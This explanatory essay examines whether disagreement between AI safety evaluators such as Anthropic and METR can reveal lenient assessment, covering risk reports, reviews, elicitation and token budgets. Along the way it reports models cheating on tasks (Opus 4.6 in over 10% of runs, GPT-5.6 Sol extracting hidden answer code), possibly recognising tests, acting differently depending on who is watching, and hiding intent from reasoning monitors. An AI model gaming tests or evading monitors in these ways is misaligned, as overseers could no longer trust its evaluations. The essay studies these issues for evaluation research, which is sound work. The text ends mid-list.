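# Disagreement between evaluators as a sign of lenient AI safety assessment

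## Who assesses AI models, and why their verdicts are hard to score

AI safety assessment means judging whether an AI model could cause serious harm and whether the safeguards around it are good enough. Assessors worry most about very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging the company running it. Several bodies often assess the same model, and they sometimes reach different answers. Because such disasters have rarely happened, nobody can settle these disagreements by looking at what happened next. But the disagreements may still be informative, because an assessor that repeatedly reaches the more reassuring answer may be too lenient.

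An *evaluator* here is any body that issues a safety verdict on a model, including the company that built it. A *verdict* is the evaluator's answer to a stated safety question, such as whether a risk is low or a safeguard is adequate.

### The evaluators and their verdicts

Developers assess their own models first, and with the most information. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report bases its overall verdict on misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. These grades are words, so a small change of wording can be the main news in a long document. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),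 a blog commentary on the 186-page report, highlighted that the misalignment verdict had moved from "very low" to "low" since the previous edition.

Government institutes also evaluate models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Superintelligence, an AI newsletter. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, with a deliberately broader scope. The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the US government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but participation remains voluntary for developers, Newsday reported.

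Outside organisations also assess AI models. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own. It accepts no payment for its assessments and has done most of them in partnership with developers, though it tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without any company involvement. Its work varies a good deal in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from Anthropic's internal report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already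 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An outside evaluator can check a developer's claims or judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both jobs in its definition of an audit, each done with deep access to non-public information. The two jobs can produce different answers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. Whether METR appears to agree with Anthropic therefore depends on whether one records its conclusion about the risk or its verdict on the report's evidence.

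### The position in December 2026

The number of such verdicts is about to grow. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety pledges from September 2026. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). They are also due to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulatory, and The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline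 for finishing their work.

Some developers have already given outsiders access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the terms much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

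More evaluators will not necessarily mean more verdicts on the same question. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce could find the tests poor while Apollo finds the models well behaved, and both could be right. There is also no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in September in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

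### Why nobody can score these verdicts against events

Bond-rating agencies also issue verdicts about uncommon bad events, and their verdicts can be scored. An agency grades thousands of borrowers, some of them default, and after a few years anyone can check whether the top-rated bonds defaulted less often than the rest. Economists have used such records to study whether agencies are more lenient with some clients. The defaults are *outcome data*, later events against which a verdict can be scored.

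A verdict that catastrophic risk is very low has almost no track record behind it. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a certain model at 1 in 1,000, and a stricter one puts it at 1 in 50. The probability of a year without a catastrophe is 0.999 if the lower estimate is right and 0.98 if the higher one is. Such a year therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.999/0.98, or about 1.02. It would take around 156 such years to favour it by twenty to one, with the model and everything around it unchanged throughout. For a thousand bonds, the same two estimates would predict about one default in a year against about twenty, so a single year would nearly settle which was right, unless defaults came in clusters.

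AI systems rarely stay unchanged for even a year. Companies retrain models, alter the software around them and replace safeguards, so a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it can mislead within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues point out. A severe verdict may also prompt the developer to add protections. If no harm follows, the verdict may have been too harsh, or the new protections may have worked. Sometimes the safeguards are also weaker than people thought. The blog commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, that Anthropic had failed to notice. Once the company found the gap, its assessment of risks from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon became less favourable in retrospect. The earlier, more favourable assessment would have passed if someone had scored it by the lack of reported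 attacks in those months.

Smaller incidents do occur and help in scoring verdicts, but they often bear on a question that the evaluators never answered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses the recent hack of the AI company Hugging Face, which involved an OpenAI agent. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release, and Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. The incident would therefore have happened even if a verdict on the finished model was sound.

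A lack of reports is sometimes useful evidence. Among its reasons for accepting Anthropic's conclusion about the February models, METR cited the lack of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key domain. That seems reasonable for judging ability, because many people had access to the model and good reason to try, and a success would have been hard to miss. A lack of reports is much weaker support for a claim about catastrophic risk, because even a badly protected model would probably go most years without a catastrophe.

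### What leniency is

*Leniency* is a systematic tendency to give more favourable verdicts than the evidence supports under the evaluator's stated standard. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning and excludes several things that look like leniency.

Some assessment errors are random. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer in the survey results behind the company's February verdict. A slip like that shows very little about the evaluator. An evaluator whose slips are reassuring about as often as they are alarming is careless, and there is a tendency to explain only if the slips are consistently reassuring.

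An evaluator is lenient when it holds a model to a lower standard than the one it announced, so openly adopting a lower standard is not leniency either. The August report lists changes to Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A reader may object that any such threshold is too loose, but an evaluator that states a loose threshold and applies it faithfully has not misled anyone about the evidence.

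Some models are incapable of the harm in question, and an evaluator who passes all of them has done nothing wrong. A high rate of favourable verdicts is therefore poor evidence of leniency by itself. Leniency depends on how well the evidence supports the verdict, so a lenient evaluator may still be right about a given model.

Verdicts are hard to score when the evidence supports more than one reading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Two honest evaluators could read such material differently. But an evaluator who always reported the most reassuring reading without mentioning the others would be claiming more than the evidence supports, and it seems fair to call that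 lenient.

### The argument from disagreement

Without outcome data, the case for finding leniency has to run through comparison. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Two evaluators answer the same question about the same model under the same standard, and they do so for a number of models or risks.
2. Some of their verdicts conflict, so in each of those cases at least one evaluator is wrong.
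3. The conflicts run mostly one way: when the two differ, the same evaluator usually gives the more favourable verdict.
4. Neither a difference in method nor chance explains this pattern.
5. Therefore that evaluator is lenient relative to the other.

The argument depends heavily on its opening premise, which requires two verdicts that cannot both be right. Real verdicts often don't meet this condition. In the case of METR's November review, Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was low. METR said it was plausible that the early warning threshold had been crossed, but this does not strictly contradict an evaluator who judges that, on balance, it had not been.

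Open disagreement over the overall verdict also seems uncommon. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low though not negligible, but disputed some of the supporting claims. In all three cases, counting the reviews of the two sections on automated research, the outside evaluator accepted the developer's conclusion but found fault with parts of the case for it. Anyone looking for disagreement will mostly have to look at the supporting claims.

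If two evaluators conflict ten times and the same one is more favourable in nine, chance is a poor explanation. A split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time if each conflict were equally likely to go either way. This calculation assumes that the ten conflicts are independent. If the evaluators are repeating the same dispute over ten versions of one model, the evidence is closer to that of a single conflict.

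Differences in method are harder to dismiss than chance because, like leniency, they can push every conflict in one direction. An evaluator with weaker tools or less time will find fewer dangerous abilities in model after model without being lenient. A model's behaviour may also vary with the evaluator. Krywko reported that researchers at Transluce found models change their behaviour according to whom they believe they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. A developer's own staff might therefore see a slightly better-behaved model than outsiders do, and report honestly on what they see.

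Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is only relative. Suppose each evaluator's numerical estimate of a risk is the risk that the evidence supports, plus a habitual shift, plus chance error. Subtracting one evaluator's estimate from the other's cancels out the supported risk, so the comparison doesn't require outcome data. But on average, the subtraction leaves only the difference between the two shifts. If evaluator A averages two points below evaluator B, A may be two points too low and B exactly right, A may be right and B two points too high, or A may be five points too low and B three points too low. The comparison therefore measures *strictness*, which is how hard it is to get a favourable verdict from one evaluator compared with others judging the same things. Determining which evaluator departs from the evidence requires information beyond their verdicts.

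Agreement alone doesn't prove that evaluators are right, because the same subtraction cancels any shift they share. Two evaluators with equal shifts will agree on average whether the shift is zero or five points. When METR and Anthropic both call a risk low, they may both have read the evidence correctly. But METR drew on data that Anthropic supplied, and if that data lacked something important, both could be wrong.

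## Lining up several assessments of one model

Evaluators mostly disagree about the supporting claims, so the first step is to break each report into separate claims. A claim here is a single statement that could be wrong while the rest of the report is right, such as that a model cannot hide its aims from its testers.

METR already reviews developers' reports claim by claim. In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, reviewers picked out 15 claims about Claude Opus 4.6 and rated each on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it.

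### What to record for each claim

For each claim and each evaluator, it helps to record the model version, the date, the evaluator's access, the evidence it used, the standard it applied and its verdict. The table does this for one claim from Anthropic's February 2026 report, that Opus 4.6 was neither at nor very close to the point of fully automating research in key fields. The outside verdict comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

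| | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Date | February 2026 | April 2026, published in May |
| Access | Its own staff, tests and records | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions |
| Main evidence | A survey of 16 staff | The same survey, METR's own tests and months of public use |
| Standard | Can the model fully automate the research? | Does strong evidence, from the report or elsewhere, support the claim? |
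| Verdict | Not at that point, or very close to it | Agrees, but finds significant faults in the reasoning |

The two verdicts match, while the dates, the evidence and the standards all differ.

The date of each assessment matters because a model's protections can change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people rated the models' answers. An evaluator who judged the filters in March 2026 would have assessed different protections from one who judged them in June.

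Assessments also need to be compared on the same standard. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report covers both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk its models add given that other companies' models exist. An evaluator who calls the marginal risk low does not contradict one who calls the absolute risk high.

It also helps to quote each verdict exactly and note where it appears. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the summary calls the risk from Claude Opus 4 "low" and the detailed assessment calls it "very low". METR plainly meant the same thing both times. But in Anthropic's August report, "low" marked a higher estimate of the risk than "very low", so a careless reader could mistake loose wording for a disagreement.

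Public reports of test results often lack these details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold does not account for chance variation, so some of these differences may mean little.

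Readers also usually couldn't find out why the scores differed. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers gave none of the basic settings and outsiders gave about a sixth. Most of these results are test scores, which are much simpler than verdicts on catastrophic risk, so the records behind safety verdicts are unlikely to be easier to compare.

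### Measurement, reading and conclusion

Two evaluators can differ about what they measured, how to interpret the measurement, or what to conclude. Anthropic's staff survey shows how evaluators can disagree on one of these points while agreeing on another.

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. At first, 11 chose "unlikely", three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with those last five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR's version differs in the measurement itself, with 15 people putting the chance below 50% and one not saying.

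The disagreement was also about what the survey could show. Its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. Even sixteen clear answers of that kind could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR also noted that the survey's title and wording might have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. It doubted that people judge AI's effect on their own work well, because its earlier experiments on programmers' productivity had suggested that they don't.

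Anthropic and METR also disagreed about the reading for a reason unrelated to the survey. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR replied that a model could speed up AI progress dramatically without doing that, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Both organisations nevertheless concluded that the risk was very low.

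Differences in interpretation are probably the most useful for finding leniency, because the evaluators have the same facts and one draws a more reassuring conclusion from them. Differences in measurement are often easier to settle, since someone can check the records, but they can come from different test settings as well as leniency.

Anyone looking for leniency should also note whether each error made the model look safer or more dangerous. Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this, and so less dangerous, than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, and slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors elsewhere in the report. A mistake like this is evidence against the idea that a developer's errors always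 make its model look safer.

### Three reviews, claim by claim

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three of its reviews from October 2025 to May 2026. The next table compares this with METR's ratings of the individual claims, and its counts include the overall conclusions. On METR's scale, a "significant" fault creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the report's main conclusion.

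| Review | Models and risk | Same overall conclusion? | Claims rated | Less than full agreement | Significant fault in reasoning or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | Yes | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| METR, March 2026 | Opus 4.6, sabotage | Yes | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| METR, May 2026 | Opus 4.6, automated research | Yes | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The assessments do not disagree in their conclusions, but comparing them claim by claim shows nine claims that METR did not fully agree with and sixteen that had a significant fault.

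In October 2025, METR mostly, but not fully, agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR thought a model might learn to conceal a bad motive without ever writing down reasoning about it.

By March the same worry had grown. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests, but METR was "uncertain", partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial. METR had also seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice the previous model's rate, although METR said the comparison was not rigorous.

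In May, METR was uncertain whether a model's inability to fully automate research was enough to keep the risk low.

These counts overstate the number of separate disputes. Three of the six reservations in March concerned particular routes to sabotage: subtly poor work on safety research, poisoned training data and interference in government decisions. For all three, METR objected that Anthropic relied on an alignment assessment that might miss too much. The staff survey appears in both the March and May reviews. Anyone who counts disagreements should therefore note which claims rest on the same evidence.

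METR was also less satisfied than Anthropic in all nine reservations. The format of a review produces much of this one-sided pattern, which makes it weaker evidence of leniency. Anthropic made a series of reassuring claims, and METR could agree with each one or fall short of agreeing, but the ratings gave it no way to say that the risk was even lower than Anthropic said. A fair test for a one-sided pattern would have both evaluators answer the same neutral question, such as how likely a certain kind of sabotage is, before seeing each other's answer.

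### Original and revised reports

Developers often revise a report after a reviewer criticises it, and some of the disagreement then disappears from the published version. METR's October 2025 review covered only the final version of Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published review listed 3 and 9. Some of those 12 issues were new, so Anthropic's revisions addressed more of the original issues than the totals suggest.

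One of those exchanges concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions, but it becomes less trustworthy if training has rewarded the model for making it look harmless. Anthropic at first told METR that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader comparing the two published documents would not learn that Anthropic's first answer was more reassuring.

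In 2026, METR began to publish separate reviews of the original and revised versions of a report. The revisions to the sabotage report removed two significant and six minor issues from METR's list. METR expected Anthropic's changes to the automated research report to remove one significant and one minor issue. The significant issue was the missing survey answer, so the summary of the updated review mentions no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In both cases, METR advises readers to use its review of the version it first received.

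The original report seems the right one to use for estimating a developer's leniency, because it shows what the developer was ready to conclude before anyone outside objected. The revised report is better for someone who only wants to know whether the published claims are sound. The change in practice makes the rows of the table hard to compare. Opus 4.6 drew more reservations than Opus 4, but for Opus 4, in October, METR rated a report that Anthropic had already corrected, while for Opus 4.6, in March, it rated the original.

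### Evidence from after the release

METR says it agrees with a claim if strong evidence supports it, whether or not the evidence comes from the report. It agreed in May partly because of its own tests and months of public use since the release. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

METR also relied on later events when judging the sabotage risk, though less heavily. It wrote in March that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

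This matters for judging leniency because Anthropic reached its verdict in February and could not have relied on what happened in March and April. So it is best to record two verdicts for METR. It agreed that the risk was very low based on everything known by late April, but it probably would not have agreed based on Anthropic's written case alone.

Later evidence also affected METR's severity grades. None of the three reviews contains a "critical" issue, the grade for a fault serious enough to change the main conclusion. But in May METR said that, without outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and graded some issues as critical if the answers were inadequate. Treating the lack of critical issues as a sign that Anthropic had judged its evidence fairly would therefore credit the company for things it learned afterwards.

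A reasonable defence of Anthropic is that a developer knows more than it writes down, so its verdict may be well founded even if its report is thin. Anthropic gave METR further private evidence, including an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this evidence meaningfully supported a lower risk, but it still needed evidence from outside Anthropic before it could call the risk very low. This makes the case that Anthropic's assessment was lenient somewhat stronger than a badly written report alone would, although METR may not have seen everything Anthropic knew.

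### Reviews and independent assessments

In all three cases METR was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written. An independent assessor instead chooses its own questions, gathers evidence and builds its own case. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes reviewers from producers of assessments in this way, and separately distinguishes generating new facts from analysing existing ones. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* similarly lists its risk assessments, its reviews of developers' assessments and its tests of models under separate headings.

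A reviewer relies largely on evidence the developer chose. Anthropic, for example, treated AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous kinds of research because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably correct, but did not investigate it deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. METR's agreement on the overall risk therefore depends partly on an assumption that neither organisation had tested properly.

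Reviewers also have to take some facts on trust. In 2025, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models. It planned to check the company's written assurances by interviewing employees. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, which is a weak check.

The inheritance is only partial, because METR brought its own test results and other people's research to the reviews, and the evidence of cheating came from that work. Still, agreement in a review mostly supports the developer's reasoning, and supports the underlying facts much less. Disagreement in a review is easier to interpret, because both sides have much the same material. Agreement between two independent assessments tends to count for more, but their disagreement is harder to interpret, because it could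 come from different tests, different information or different questions.

Independent assessments can also be hard to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Buck considers the report very hard to use for comparing the companies, and notes that this was deliberate. By contrast, he considers the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's tests of DeepSeek's models easy to compare with tests of other developers' models.

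The record should also include the terms of publication. Anthropic could veto both of METR's reviews in 2026, although it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no such veto, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). If developers can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set.

### The Belfer Center's collection of findings

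The examples so far come from one outside evaluator and one developer. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, covers a much wider collection. They gathered 1,120 separate findings about advanced models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

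The Belfer Center study examined whether anyone acts on adverse findings. Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 had no publicly documented company response that was specific, proportionate and tied to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in one case.

This work is useful for comparing evaluators mainly because it has already broken hundreds of reports into separate findings. The next step would be to sort the findings by model version and question, then look for cases where two or more evaluators answered the same question about the same version. Developers' own verdicts would have to come from elsewhere, since the collection covers only outside evaluations.

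The study was not designed to measure agreement between evaluators, and its figures can mislead if used that way. About 19% of the findings were adverse, but the other 81% were not necessarily favourable, because many findings may not have been verdicts on safety. If one evaluator reported a hazard and another did not, the second may never have looked for it. The lack of a company response is also poor evidence that the company disagreed, because it may have accepted the finding and fixed the problem without saying so publicly.

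## Separating leniency from differences in method

Evaluators can test the same model for the same ability and get quite different results, even when none of them has a reason to be lenient. The US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes found this in late 2024, when they ran a joint trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the trial. The institutes wanted to learn about testing much more than about the model, so they used old public tests, and none of them stood to gain from a high or low score.

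On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the model at first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US had used the same eight examples. The institutes then shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to two settings.

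One was output parsing, how a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. A parser can mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote it in an unexpected form. The other was the limit on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A model that hits the limit partway through its reasoning gives no answer and gets no credit.

After the fixes, Singapore scored 96.2%, which shrank its gap with the US from 6.5 points to 0.2. The UK stayed 1.6 points below the US, slightly more than their stated margins of error cover. Careful testers can evidently differ by a point or two even after conferring.

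The institutes also gave the model a reading test that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up answers. The scores differed because of deliberate choices, not mistakes. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and scored 77.5. The US wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its prompt, and scored 82.7. The institutes varied several things at once, so the trial doesn't show how much each choice contributed.

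More recent work has found effects at least as large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of six leading models, found that asking the same questions in multiple-choice instead of open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. It also found that one arrangement of the software around the models made Anthropic's Opus more sycophantic (too ready to agree with users) by 16.8 points and Meta's Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a difference in method by adding a fixed number of points, and have to rerun the test on the model in question.

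### When weak testing makes a model look safe

In a test for a dangerous ability, a low score is the favourable result. *Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing power. An evaluator that makes little effort tends to get low scores and therefore give favourable verdicts.

Whether an evaluator that misses an ability is being lenient depends on what it claims. A report that the model failed certain tasks under certain settings is accurate, but a claim that the model lacks the ability needs evidence that the evaluator tried hard to find it.

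Better prompting can also make a result more reassuring. The reading test partly measures how often a model makes things up, so the US institute's extra work made Llama look more reliable. Anyone comparing two methods should first work out which result would be reassuring.

Meta's security tests from 2024 are a clear case of weak elicitation. Some required a model to exploit a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write past the end of its allotted memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1, and Meta concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. But Meta had shown the model a program's source code and asked for a single answer, without giving it a chance to reason first.

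Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, repeated the tests with a debugger, a tool for running Python code and up to 16 steps per attempt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. With Meta's original prompt it reached only 0.20 after twenty attempts, so most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. Adding one sentence that told a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its score with twenty attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

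Meta's evidence did not support its conclusion, though the conclusion may have been right. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models would have to improve substantially before they mattered much in everyday security research. Meta had no obvious reason to go easy on a competitor's model, so the weak method was probably an oversight. An evaluator that keeps making such oversights is lenient even if its motives are honest.

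The retest also had a flaw, which shows that the higher of two scores is not always the more accurate one. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 on a second group of tasks, but some of them had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. With that solution removed, the score was 0.55.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected similar cases from developers' reports. On a subset of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, where METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed several attempts and recalculated the score as about 0.72. Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they show that weak elicitation happens but not how often.

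The number of attempts allowed matters a lot. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. The right number to allow depends on the threat. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. For that threat, the score on a single attempt may better reflect the real danger.

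### How much computing a test allows

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on each task. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold.

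Caps also affect time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models' horizon for hacking, at 80% reliability, was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest ones first. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Long, difficult tasks like this are probably the most relevant to catastrophic risk.

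Newer models gained more from extra computing than older ones did. An evaluator that keeps the same computing cap year after year will therefore gradually become more lenient unless it changes what it claims.

AISI itself had been using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledged understated what leading models could do. It also stated the cap with its results. For example, it estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes. That seems a good way to use a low cap without being lenient, because readers can see that the figure is not an upper limit.

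A low cap does not always matter. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared models' scores at evaluators' usual budgets with their scores at larger ones. The larger budgets added about 12 points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and about the same on a hard mathematics benchmark, though the researchers tested only 12 of its problems. On a medical benchmark, a budget about 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points. On a programming benchmark where evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget also added 0.3 points.

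A simple check is to compare a model's score at the full cap with its score at half the cap. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, the evaluator has found only a lower bound.

Evaluators can also help a model too much. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Few users could give such feedback on expert questions, so the higher score may overstate how well the model would do for them.

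Cost is a fairly weak excuse for a low token cap. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's hacking set would cost about $3,550 per model, which is very little for a large developer making a claim about catastrophic risk.

### Solutions that break the rules

Two evaluators can also score the same runs differently. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

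METR calculated the horizon, this time at 50% reliability, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

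METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest and so most reassuring figure, 11.3 hours. METR followed this announced rule, published the other two figures and said that none of the three was robust, so it was not being lenient. It also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An evaluator that published only the 11.3-hour figure, as a firm estimate, would have claimed much more than the evidence supports.

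METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI ability and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion therefore depended partly on OpenAI's own measurements, but not on how METR scored the cheating.

METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A second evaluator that gave the same model clearer instructions might see less cheating and get a different estimate for that reason alone.

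### Coverage, measurement and weight

A full safety report combines many tests, so two reports can differ in several ways at once. Economists have dealt with a similar problem in ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) studied six agencies that all rated the same 924 companies.

These ratings resemble AI safety verdicts because no clear outcome, such as a default, shows which agency was right. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. Investors pay for these ratings, whereas the companies being rated pay for credit ratings, so a wish to please a paying company is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

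Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- *Scope* is what a rating covers. One agency may consider lobbying while another ignores it.
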